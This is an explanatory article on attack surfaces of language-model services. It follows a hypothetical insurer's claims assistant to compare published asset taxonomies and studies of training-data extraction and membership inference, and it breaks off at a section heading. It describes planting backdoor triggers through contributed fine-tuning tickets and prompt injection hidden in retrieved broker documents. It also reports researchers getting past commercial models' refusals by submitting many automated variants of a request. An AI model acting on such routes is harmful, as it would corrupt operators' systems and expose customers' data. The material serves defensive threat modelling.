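# The assets of a language-model service as targets for attack

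## What are the assets of a language-model service, and what counts as attacking one?

A language-model service is a computer system that answers its users with text from a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues. The service also includes the documents the model draws on, the operator's instructions to it, records of what people asked, and the usual servers, accounts and keys. Security engineers call these parts assets, and an attacker may want to steal any of them, alter them or put them out of use. Two fields study such attacks: computer security, which has long protected files and networks, and adversarial machine learning, a younger field concerned with attacks that exploit how models learn from data.

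### One question to a claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer has a claims assistant on its website. Its engineers downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. The model runs on the insurer's own servers. The engineers also fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further, on several years of past support tickets so that its answers would resemble those of experienced claims staff.

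A customer asks their insurer online whether their policy covers the floor after a pipe burst under the kitchen. The question travels encrypted to the insurer's web server, but anyone along the route can still see its size and timing. The server adds it to the earlier turns of the conversation. The session data consists of those turns, the replies and any context the service keeps. In this case, it already includes an address and a description of the damage.

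Next the service looks for relevant text. A second, smaller model turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. The service compares this list with those in its retrieval store, the document collection it searches for each question. The insurer's store holds its public standard policy wordings and the schedules of individual customers, which are private because they give the address, the sum insured and the excess. Outside brokers upload some of these schedules. The search returns two passages on water damage and the customer's own schedule. Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

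The service then combines the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the conversation and the question, in that order, into a single input for the model. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as never to promise a payout and to pass large claims to a human. The model, whose weights are loaded in memory, generates a reply piece by piece. Its hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose, including the width of the network and the sampling temperature, which controls how far the model may depart from the most likely next word. The reply and any confidence scores that the service returns with it are outputs.

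Finally, the service writes the question, the passages and the reply to a log, which staff read to find mistakes. Every few months the engineers pick out good conversations and fine-tune the model on them, so the question about the kitchen floor may end up as training data. Before each release they run a set of test questions and record where the model fails. That record would save an attacker much of the work of finding those failures.

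### Assets, threats and attacks

The broadest definition of *asset* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "Anything that has value to a person or organization", and other definitions there include intangible things such as reputation. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), distinguishes assets that are valuable in themselves from assets that matter because they protect those or offer a step towards them. The insurer's ticket archive is valuable in itself, while the key that decrypts it is useful to a thief only as a way in. A thief who wants the tickets needs both, so both belong on the list. Published lists disagree on how to divide up the rest, and the Intel researchers settle on eight types.

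One of NIST's plainer definitions of *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger with a harmful effect. The insurer has two kinds. An unpatched web server is a conventional vulnerability, while a model that obeys instructions hidden in a broker's document has a weakness that comes from the way language models work. An attacker can use one kind to exploit the other, for example by using a fault in the web server to rewrite what the model reads.

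Under one of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *threat*, a threat is the potential cause of an unacceptable loss, together with the consequences of that loss. For example, a rival copying the ticket archive is a threat, while the weak password that would let the rival in is a vulnerability. A threat model systematically sets out what someone could attack, who would do it, by what route and with what effect. NIST's glossary entry for *threat modeling* describes it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence, and that can be applied to something as small as a single piece of data.

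Security engineers classify the harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Open Source Security Foundation's *CIA Triad* reprints definitions of all three. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity means guarding it against improper change or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. At the insurer, a leaked schedule damages confidentiality, a doctored policy wording damages integrity, and a flood of computationally demanding questions that leaves real customers waiting damages availability.

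EAC's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017), a glossary from the US Election Assistance Commission, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to services, resources or information, or an attempt to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. Failed attempts therefore count. The second part of the definition matters more for a language-model service. A customer might log in properly and send ten thousand questions in order to reconstruct the fine-tuned model, or a claimant might file a misleading ticket in the hope that the next model will learn from it. Both are attacks under the second part, even though both people use the product as the insurer offers it and gain no access that the insurer did not grant.

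For generative systems, NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning adds "misuse enablement", where the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. This aim fits the three classes badly. Someone who gets the claims assistant to draft scam letters has taken no data and altered no files. One could call this a breach of integrity, since the assistant is no longer doing its job, but the people harmed may never have dealt with the insurer.

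### Four kinds of attacker

The first kind of attacker is an outsider with query access, who can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but has no access to its files. As NIST points out, query access is more useful to the attacker if the service lets users adjust the temperature or see the probabilities behind each word. The insurer's website offers neither, though its internal programming interface might.

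A contributor of data supplies text that the service will later learn from or read. At the insurer, contributors include brokers, as well as repair firms whose reports go into tickets. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes control over part of the training data from control over resources, such as documents and web pages, that the model takes in while it runs. A repair firm has the first kind of control, because its reports reach the model only through fine-tuning, while a broker who uploads a schedule has the second.

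A network observer, for instance on a shared office network or at an internet provider, can see traffic but cannot decrypt it. NIST omits this position from its list of four attacker capabilities for generative systems because it leaves traditional attacks to other taxonomies, but the insurer has to include them.

The last type of attacker is an insider or intruder with access to files, who could be an engineer, a contractor, or a stranger using an engineer's password. Because the insurer chose an open-weight model, anyone can download the original weights, and an attacker who knows which model the insurer runs can practice on an identical copy. Only the fine-tuned version is secret. Changing the copy on the insurer's servers still requires access to those servers.

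People move between these roles, and their access is often legitimate. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) also uses four attacker types and maps each to the assets it can reach "legitimately or illegitimately". Including both kinds of access seems right, because a list of only break-ins would miss the broker.

### Nine capabilities

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are too coarse as categories for attacks on a language-model service. A customer who gets the model to reveal one sentence of its system prompt and an intruder who copies every file have both breached confidentiality, but a sensible defender would treat the two breaches differently. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore divide confidentiality into four capabilities and integrity into another four, but don't divide availability. A capability is the degree to which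 an attacker can read, change or withhold a particular asset, so one attacker usually has different capabilities over different assets.

To *inspect* an asset is to read all of it, as when an intruder copies the entire ticket archive. To *partially inspect* it is to read a portion, as when a search bug retrieves part of a neighbour's schedule in response to a customer's question and the assistant quotes it. To *indirectly inspect* it is to infer its properties from something else without seeing it. For example, someone could give the assistant the wording of an old ticket and judge from the replies whether that ticket was in the fine-tuning data. The insurer does not deploy the tickets with the model, but the weights retain traces of them. The weakest way of reading an asset is to *monitor* it, which means observing whether and how often the service uses it. A network observer who counts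 requests to the assistant after a storm learns how busy it is, but not what anyone asked.

Attackers can use indirect inspection of an asset to gain full inspection of it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attacker who times a model's computations (indirect inspection) and matches the timings to known designs to identify the architecture (full inspection). The timings are useless without the matching, so a defender can leave them observable but remove their correlation with the architecture by writing code that takes the same time whatever it computes.

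For write access, an attacker who can *make arbitrary changes* can alter any part of an asset without constraint. An intruder with full rights on the model server, for example, could replace the weights file. An attacker who can *make limited changes* can alter only part of an asset, or can make only changes that meet some condition. An employee who maintains the home-insurance wordings can edit only those, and the edits have to look plausible to a reviewer. An attacker who can *influence* an asset can change it indirectly, usually through another asset it depends on. Anyone who tampers with the tickets influences the weights at the next fine-tuning. An attacker who can *contribute* to an asset can add data to it without being able to read the rest, as a customer does by filing a ticket.

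The ninth capability is to *withhold* an asset, or make it unavailable, by overloading the service or damaging the asset itself. For example, an attacker can delete the search index so that the assistant answers without any policy text.

A strong capability normally includes weaker ones, and the Intel scheme deliberately assumes that it always does. For example, it assumes that anyone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also inspect it. This is not always true of real systems, where an account may have permission to write to a folder but not to read it. The researchers prefer to be cautious and let defenders remove what does not apply.

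If the outsider and the contributor use only the access they have been given, the scheme applies to the insurer roughly as follows.

| Attacker | Retrieval store | Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned weights | Another customer's session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with query access | Partially inspect, where replies quote it | Contribute, through reused logs | Indirectly inspect, through replies | Nothing, if the service keeps sessions apart |
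| Contributor of data | Contribute | Contribute | Influence, after the next fine-tuning | Contribute, if the search picks the planted text |
| Network observer | Monitor, at most | Nothing | Indirectly inspect, through timing | Indirectly inspect, through packet size and timing |
| Insider or intruder with files | Inspect, and change if permissions allow | The same | The same | The same |

### Writing without reading

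Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues rank "contribute" as the seventh strongest of nine capabilities, below even indirect inspection, yet they call it "uniquely prevalent, and devastating" for AI. These judgements are compatible because, although contributing gives an attacker very little control over the asset itself, a language-model service can turn that limited control into control over something else.

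A false ticket in an ordinary claims database is one false record. It may cost the insurer money, but it doesn't change how the program calculates payouts, because programmers wrote those rules. A model learns its rules from data, so adding tickets to the fine-tuning set may change the rules for every customer. Suppose a fraudster files a series of small, honest-looking claims that staff approve, each containing the same odd phrase. If fine-tuning ties the phrase to approval, the model could later approve a much larger claim that contains it. This would be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The fraudster needs to be able to contribute to the training data and to get the trigger into a later input. The Intel researchers describe four ways of corrupting training data to create a backdoor. Three involve altering other people's data, in a public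 dataset, in the victim's storage or at the moment of training. The fourth requires only that attackers submit some data of their own, without breaking into the victim's systems.

Services that only read outside text have the same problem, even if they never train on it. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. It compares this with SQL injection, in which a database runs a command that someone typed into a form. The claims assistant receives its system prompt, a broker's schedule and the customer's question as one run of text, so it may follow a sentence in the schedule that reads like an instruction. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although its operator did not intend it to. The broker has full control of the schedule, which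 is part of the input, and can therefore influence the reply without seeing the customer's question.

The insurer connects the two routes by reusing its logs as fine-tuning data, because every customer with query access then also contributes training data. What a stranger types can enter the logs, change the weights through fine-tuning, and so affect the answers that other customers receive.

Contribution is still not easy to exploit, because the attacker cannot see how the service will use what they write. The engineers who select conversations may discard the planted ones, a reviewer may notice the odd phrase, and a planted passage has no effect unless the search ranks it close to somebody's question. These obstacles vary in difficulty, but the attacker does not have to get past a login page.

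Conventional threat models tend to miss this route because they describe an attacker by network position, login and privileges. In *penetration testing*, hired attackers probe a system. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that testers should document what an attacker can influence through prompts, uploaded documents, ticket comments, logs or feedback as carefully as they document access levels. An ordinary policyholder has almost no rights in the insurer's access table, but a table of influence would show that the policyholder has a route into the training data.

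## Which assets do the published lists name, and where do the lists differ?

An insurer could list its assets by following one customer's question through the service and writing down everything it touches, but it would miss some, such as the learning rate its engineers chose for fine-tuning. Several organisations have published lists to check against. These lists differ in the number of kinds of asset and even in the meaning of "input data", so anyone who borrows one needs to know what its terms mean.

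### The Cloud Security Alliance's five groups

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy*, Burke, Capotondi and colleagues divide the assets of a service into data and four other groups. The Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, released the document on 10 June 2024 to provide a common vocabulary for discussing the risks of language models.

The data group has ten entries. Three are bodies of text: the data used to train and test a model, the extra data used to fine-tune it, and the data it retrieves at query time. Data cards are records about those datasets. "Input data" means the system prompt. User session data, model output and logs cover what happens while people use the service. The remaining two entries are the weights and the hyperparameters.

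Besides the data group, the list includes the operating environment, which consists of the clouds used to store the training data, train and run the model, and host the applications, along with access management and monitoring. The model group contains foundation models (large general models that others build on), fine-tuned and domain-specific models, and model cards, which record details such as a model's owner and performance. Orchestrated services are the software around the model, including caches, gateways that filter malicious inputs, plug-ins, and agents that plan or call other programs. Applications are what users see, which at the insurer is the claims assistant.

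Some entries are hard to treat as assets. The entry "open source vs. closed source models" is a choice about licensing, which nobody can steal. An attacker could disrupt monitoring, but it is listed under both the operating environment and the orchestrated services, so a team using the list would have to decide whether to count it twice.

### Three lists with other purposes

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use only eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, output details, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, validation or monitoring criteria, and validation or monitoring results. Each type has components, which are also assets. The components of an input, for example, include the user's question, the earlier turns, the retrieved passages and the system prompt. The researchers keep the types general so that a defender can describe an attack once in terms of these types and reuse the description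 for other products.

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), short for "systematisation of knowledge", surveys compound AI systems, which combine several models with databases and other software. It names four "secret assets": training data, the model as intellectual property, the knowledge database (the retrieval store) and inference data (users' queries). Software and hardware appear in the survey mainly as routes to those assets.

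*Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, contains the oldest and longest of the lists. It defines about seventy assets in six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. Actors include data scientists and cloud providers, so a person can be an asset. Artefacts include designs, policies, test cases and other working documents.

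| Part of the service | Burke and colleagues | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Data, two entries | Dataset | Training data | Data, ten kinds |
| Retrieval store | Data | Dataset; inputs once retrieved | Knowledge database | No entry; data indexes come closest |
| System prompt | Data, as "input data" | Inputs | No entry | No entry |
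| Customer's question and earlier turns | Data, as session data | Inputs | Inference data | No entry |
| Reply | Data | Outputs | No entry | No entry |
| Confidence scores | No separate entry | Output details | No entry | No entry |
| Weights | Data, and again under model | Model parameters | Model property | Models |
| Learning rate | Data | Hyperparameters | Model property | Models |
| Test results | Partly, in logs and model cards | Validation results | No entry | Models, as "model performance" |
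| Records about datasets | Data cards | Dataset, as metadata | No entry | Artefacts, as metadata schemata |
| Servers and software | Environment; orchestrated services | No type | No entry | Environment and tools |
| Staff | No entry | No type | No entry | Actors |

Most of the gaps in ENISA's column exist because ENISA was writing two years before ChatGPT. Its list covers machine learning in general, and it described its mapping of assets as unfinished. Banerjee and colleagues list secrets, so the insurer's standard policy wording, which isn't secret, falls outside their list. They do add that a knowledge database has to stay accurate and available. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat servers and software as the places where vulnerabilities occur, and ask what each vulnerability would let an attacker do to one of the eight types.

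### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

NIST organises its 2025 taxonomy by learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so assets appear only as things an attacker controls or learns about. In a presentation of this approach, lead author Vassilev names control over the training set, the model and the source code, as well as query access. The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, it describes the steps an attacker takes and common techniques for each. To build an asset inventory from either source, the insurer would have to go through the attacks and note which assets each one involves.

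The AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security from the software-security community OWASP, lists twelve AI-specific assets in its *General controls*. Most match Intel's types, but the list also includes documentation of models and experiments, data and models from external sources, and "intended model behaviour". Intended model behaviour is unusual because nobody can copy or delete it, but including it lets the list cover misuse, such as getting the claims assistant to write scam letters. OWASP's vocabulary may well spread, since OWASP says the Exchange contributed substantially to ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance standard on AI security published in October 2026.

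### Weights, inputs and output details

Burke and colleagues count weights as data and list fine-tuned models in a separate group, so the insurer's model appears once as a file of numbers and once as a product. Counting weights as data is defensible because they sit on a disk, a thief can copy them, and encryption and access permissions protect them like any other file. But an engineer can remove a customer's details from the ticket archive by searching for the name and deleting the record, while the weights contain no such record, even if training left traces of the ticket in them. The Intel scheme makes this problem easier to see because it separates parameters from datasets and lists parameters as dependent on datasets.

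"Input data" is more likely to cause a mistake. In the Alliance's taxonomy it means the system-level prompt, and the customer's question belongs to user session data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues put both under inputs. OWASP calls the question "model input" and the system prompt "augmentation data", its term for anything the service inserts into the input automatically. If the insurer's security team works from the Alliance's list and asks a contractor to encrypt all input data, a contractor who takes the phrase in its ordinary sense will encrypt the customers' questions and leave the system prompt in a readable configuration file.

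A single type for the system prompt and the questions suits someone asking what an attacker could insert into the model's combined input. But someone who sets permissions needs two entries, because the insurer stores the system prompt and the questions in different places and different people write them.

Intel's list separates outputs from output details, which include confidence scores, the input features that most affected the result, and step-by-step reasoning. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make this distinction because attacks often require a particular detail. It can also help a team decide what to withhold. The insurer has to send its customers a reply, but it can leave out the confidence scores, and few customers would notice. The Alliance has a single entry for output, so a team that uses its list could easily overlook that option.

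### Why attackers would want test results and data cards

The Alliance's ten data assets include the insurer's test questions but not the engineers' record of failures, though parts of that record could end up in logs or on a model card. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list such results as a separate type of asset. They have another type for criteria, which covers the rules for data quality, the performance a model must reach and the conditions for stopping training.

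They consider validation results highly valuable to an attacker, because a model's biases and the rare cases it handles badly show where to attack next. If the engineers' notes show that the assistant misreads claims with two dates, a fraudster who has the notes can file such a claim without first sending probing questions that the insurer might notice. The criteria would help a contributor of data, because someone who knows the threshold at which the insurer's filter rejects a ticket can write tickets that pass.

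Changing the results may do more damage than reading them. Developers use the results to decide what more data to collect, which hyperparameters to change, and which guardrails (the filters around a model) to install. An attacker who removes a failure from the report has a fair chance of keeping that weakness in the released model.

Validation data can also be a target. ENISA describes early stopping, in which developers end training once the model's error on a validation dataset rises too far. It also lists a threat in which an attacker cuts training short by corrupting that dataset. Presumably the corrupted examples raise the error, so the developers stop too early.

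The insurer's test results, which list the assistant's weaknesses, may also be stored on a contractor's server. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, validation has become so complex that specialists increasingly do it with their own tools, on separate infrastructure.

A data card records a dataset's origin, owner, sensitivity and applicable regulations, but not the tickets or policy schedules themselves. Burke and colleagues want one for every dataset. A thief inside the insurer's network could use the cards to find which of several hundred folders hold personal data and which employee to target with a phishing email. Someone planning to poison the data could learn which repair firms supply the tickets. Model cards add which datasets a model was trained on and in what order. An attacker who can edit a card could mark a sensitive dataset as public, which could lead the insurer's own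 staff to mishandle it. These uses are inferred from what the cards contain, not from any recorded theft.

OWASP recommends treating technical details as an asset because they help attackers choose and tailor an attack, but it warns that the duty to be transparent may require publishing some of them. The Alliance's cards are meant to show managers and regulators what an application uses, so hiding them completely would defeat their purpose. The insurer could publish a short version of each card and restrict access to the full one.

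### What a good classification has to do

None of the lists meets all three requirements for a classification of assets. A classification should cover everything the service holds, put each object in one class, and use classes that affect what a defender does.

The shorter lists do not fully cover credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use an encryption key as an example of an asset, but it fits none of their eight types. Banerjee and colleagues have no class for credentials either. They do mention earlier work that recovered a user's SSH key, which gives access to a remote machine, from training data, so a credential can also be inside another asset. The Alliance covers credentials only through access management.

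ENISA includes access control lists, the tables that record who may read or change what, and explains how they go wrong. Administrators give permissions to groups and put groups inside other groups, until it is hard to trace who has inherited which permissions. An untrusted data source may then gain the right to update a dataset without anyone intending it. OWASP takes the simplest approach, naming code, configuration and secrets as conventional assets alongside the AI-specific ones.

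Several lists include embeddings but class them differently. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues class them as encoded data within a dataset. Banerjee and colleagues class the relations between words in an embedding model as model property, because an attacker can use them for membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in the training data). OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* classes stored embeddings as augmentation data and advises defenders to give backups of them the same sensitivity level as the source documents, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct the text from the embeddings. The class matters because the insurer, if it regarded embeddings as a technical by-product, might rate a leak as minor and fail to report that customers' schedules were exposed.

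The word "cache" covers two different things. The Alliance lists caching services, which store inputs and predictions to avoid repeating computation, under orchestrated services. A team that follows this grouping may hand the cache to whoever runs the software and forget that it holds customers' questions. The other kind of cache holds intermediate values in memory while a model writes a reply. In Intel's scheme these values are activations, which count as model parameters, so the two caches fall into different categories.

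Agent memory consists of notes that an agent keeps during a task or from one session to the next. Neither ENISA nor Banerjee and colleagues have an entry for it, and the Alliance lists agents but doesn't mention their memory. OWASP treats memory as augmentation data. That single class is too coarse, because OWASP also calls for separate controls for text planted in the current conversation, false entries in a lasting store, and planted text that survives into another session.

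Burke and colleagues define hyperparameters as settings specified during training. This definition can leave out the sampling temperature, which the insurer sets when it runs the model. Banerjee and colleagues include the temperature.

The lists also differ in how useful their classes are. ENISA notes the affected categories for each of its 74 threats, but "Data" could refer to any of ten kinds of dataset, some of which barely differ. For example, ENISA defines a validation dataset as a labelled dataset used for a different purpose and usually collected in different circumstances. Burke and colleagues give nine categories of threat but don't systematically link them to the assets they list. Intel's types are the most useful, because its researchers describe each attack as a set of types and the minimum an attacker must be able to do to each.

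### One session log in several classes

One record can fall into several of the Alliance's classes at once. The customer's conversation about the kitchen floor, for example, is user session data because it contains the query, the reply and the context. The reply is also model output data, and the whole record is log data because logs include prompts and responses. When the engineers choose the conversation for fine-tuning some months later, it becomes fine-tuning data too.

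The Alliance's definitions of session, output and log data overlap, but better wording could separate them. The log would still become training data however the terms were defined, because the insurer reuses it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow for this kind of change, since they expect the same asset to give an attacker different capabilities at different stages. In their scheme, the question starts as an input and the reply as an output, and both become components of a dataset when the engineers collect them.

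In Banerjee and colleagues' scheme, the customer's question moves from inference data to training data, and its owner becomes less clear. They define the owner of inference data as the user who supplies it, and the owner of training data as whoever owns the private data used in training. Here, that could be the insurer, which compiled the dataset, or still the customer, whose address is in it.

The insurer has different work to do for each of these roles. It must keep other customers from seeing the session. Staff need to read the log, so someone must decide which staff and for how long. The fine-tuning data must be checked for planted text before training, because deleting a conversation afterwards does not remove its effect on the weights. If the inventory allows only one class per object, some of this work will probably have no owner. It is safer to enter the conversation once, with all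 its roles and the location of every copy. OWASP advises removing or anonymising data once nobody needs it, which the insurer cannot do for an unrecorded copy in the fine-tuning set.

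## Can training and fine-tuning data be recovered from a deployed model?

An attacker can recover some training and fine-tuning data from a deployed model. Fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights that help the insurer's model predict the wording of old tickets, and a model that predicts a ticket well enough can reproduce it. Researchers with only query access to commercial models have recovered passages, and occasionally whole books, from them. Most training text has not been recovered this way. The amount that can be recovered depends heavily on how often a text appeared in training and how many attempts the attacker can make.

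### Measuring memorisation

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights encode that text in some form. Extraction happens when the model reproduces the text in its output. A model can memorise a text that nobody has found a way to extract, so a failed extraction attempt doesn't prove that the weights don't encode it.

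In the usual test, a researcher takes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this split as common. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough that an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose this length by comparing a large training dataset with news articles written after it. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared sequence longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

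A single attempt can mislead, because most services pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different continuations. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore ask how many attempts an attacker would need. If the model produces the right continuation with probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

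Suppose the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. Then p, the chance that a single sample reproduces the text, is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, and the attacker will need about 194 samples on average. The chance of having seen the text is 63% after 194 samples and reaches 90% after 446. A fairly small difference in the probability of each token decides whether the attack is trivial or a waste of money. At 0.99 the attacker should expect to need fewer than two samples, and at 0.8 about 70,000.

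These numbers assume random sampling. If the insurer set the temperature to zero, the assistant would always choose the likeliest token and would produce this particular text at the first attempt, since a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the likeliest. But this setting can also miss memorised text. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, the correct token ranked second at one point, and the output was wrong from there on. With random sampling, the whole continuation had a 16.2% chance of appearing, so an attacker would need about six tries.

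Researchers tested 10,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, which is part of the training data for the open research models called Pythia. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia completed 1.3% of the emails when the most likely token was chosen at each step, and up to about 9% with repeated sampling. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the figures were about 3% and 16%. As a check, the researchers also tested the smaller model on emails it had never seen. Even with a very large number of samples, fewer than 1% of those emails had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, compared with more than 5% of the training emails.

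The test favors the attacker in one respect, because it supplies the true beginning of the text. A stranger doesn't have the first half of another customer's ticket, but tickets often open with the same form wording, and a repair firm knows how its own reports begin.

### From ChatGPT to whole books

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from gpt-3.5-turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, without knowing what the training data contained. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens the model produced belonged to long copied passages. The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made the model drop its chat style and produce text resembling raw web pages, and copied passages became about 150 times as frequent. With $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They identified these passages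 by searching for them in nine terabytes of public web text. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised ones in 16.9%.

That attack worked only on that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. It is now of historical interest, but it showed that chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

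Later work tried to extract much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) showed that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, could reproduce entire books almost word for word, according to Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Extracting books from production language models*. Extraction is easier with open weights because anyone who holds them can control exactly how the model chooses its tokens. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know whether the same was possible through the restricted interfaces of commercial services.

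In August and September 2025, the researchers tested four such models on thirteen books. They supplied the opening sentence or two of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more if the answer roughly matched the book. Two of the models complied at once, while the other two refused until the researchers had automatically submitted many variants of the request. The researchers counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words, to exclude coincidental matches. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* are below, and the cost covers the repeated requests to continue.

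| Model | Bypass of refusals needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The table's figures can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and report single runs. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4% reflects the procedure as well as what the model memorized.

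In most of their experiments, they recovered 10% of a book or less, and they had mainly picked books that Llama was known to have memorised heavily. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed at the first step, as expected. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the prices and the refusals may no longer hold. The difference in the data matters more for the insurer. A famous novel exists in many copies and excerpts online, whereas a ticket about a kitchen floor probably exists only once.

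### Can fine-tuning bring back older text?

When the insurer fine-tuned its open-weight model, it also inherited any training text the model had already memorized. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce such text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, in some cases after being fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on other authors.

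Cooper considers that figure invalid. It counts any match of five consecutive words, pooled over 100 samples for each excerpt, and five words can easily match by chance. The prompts also summarized the passages being tested, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, which would have required running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should set the threshold for extraction by measuring how readily a model produces comparable text that was not in its training data. Cooper also estimates that the experiments cost thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands, to obtain scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without a copy of the book.

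Cooper complains in a note that the paper gives no breakdown by length of match. The revised text of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes one, and it largely supports the complaint. In the tests across authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but about three quarters of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of more than 50. If only matches of more than 50 words count, which is close to the usual standard, the average drops from about half a book to roughly 3%. The share is much higher for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words, which neither chance nor leading prompts could plausibly explain.

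Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can expose earlier training data, so the disagreement is about how much. Cooper cites experiments in which a colleague fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and obtained passages from *New York Times* articles. But *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that fine-tuning programming models made some of their earlier training data harder to extract, and Liu and colleagues themselves got far less text after fine-tuning on machine-written stories. None of these studies used fine-tuning data similar to insurance tickets.

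### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has the text and only has to find out whether the model was trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. For example, if the fine-tuning set contained only disputed claims, learning that a claim was in the set reveals that it was disputed. Membership inference can also help a publisher who suspects that a developer used its articles without permission.

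To test whether a model was trained on a particular text, the attacker first computes a score, usually the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. A low loss is weak evidence by itself, because any competent model predicts stock phrases well. The strongest attacks therefore compare the score with those of reference models. The attacker trains many models like the target on random subsets of similar data, about half of which include the text, then checks whether the target's score better fits the scores of the models that trained on the text or of those that didn't.

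Training reference models takes so much compute that researchers had mostly done it only at small scale. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on a public collection of web text. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a text from the training data gets a higher membership score than one from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With 128 reference models per attack and one pass through the data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on model size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%.

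An attack with an AUC below 0.7 does better than guessing but gives only weak evidence about whether any one document was in the training data. Even that figure is optimistic, because the attacker in this test knew the model's design and could train on data from the same source. Few attackers could do this against a large commercial model, and attacks that need fewer resources do worse.

Several earlier papers nevertheless reported AUCs of around 0.8 for attacks that need little computation. Hayes and colleagues explain why other researchers came to doubt these results. The experimenters didn't know exactly what the models had trained on, so they used older texts as members and texts from after the training cut-off as non-members. The two groups therefore differed in age as well as membership. If someone tested the insurer's model with tickets from 2023 against tickets from 2026, the newer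 ones would mention new products and recent storms, and a method that only recognised recent vocabulary would appear to detect training data. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, these attacks often did barely better than guessing.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could infer that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it, so defenders have to test for each separately.

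### Why fine-tuning data may be more exposed

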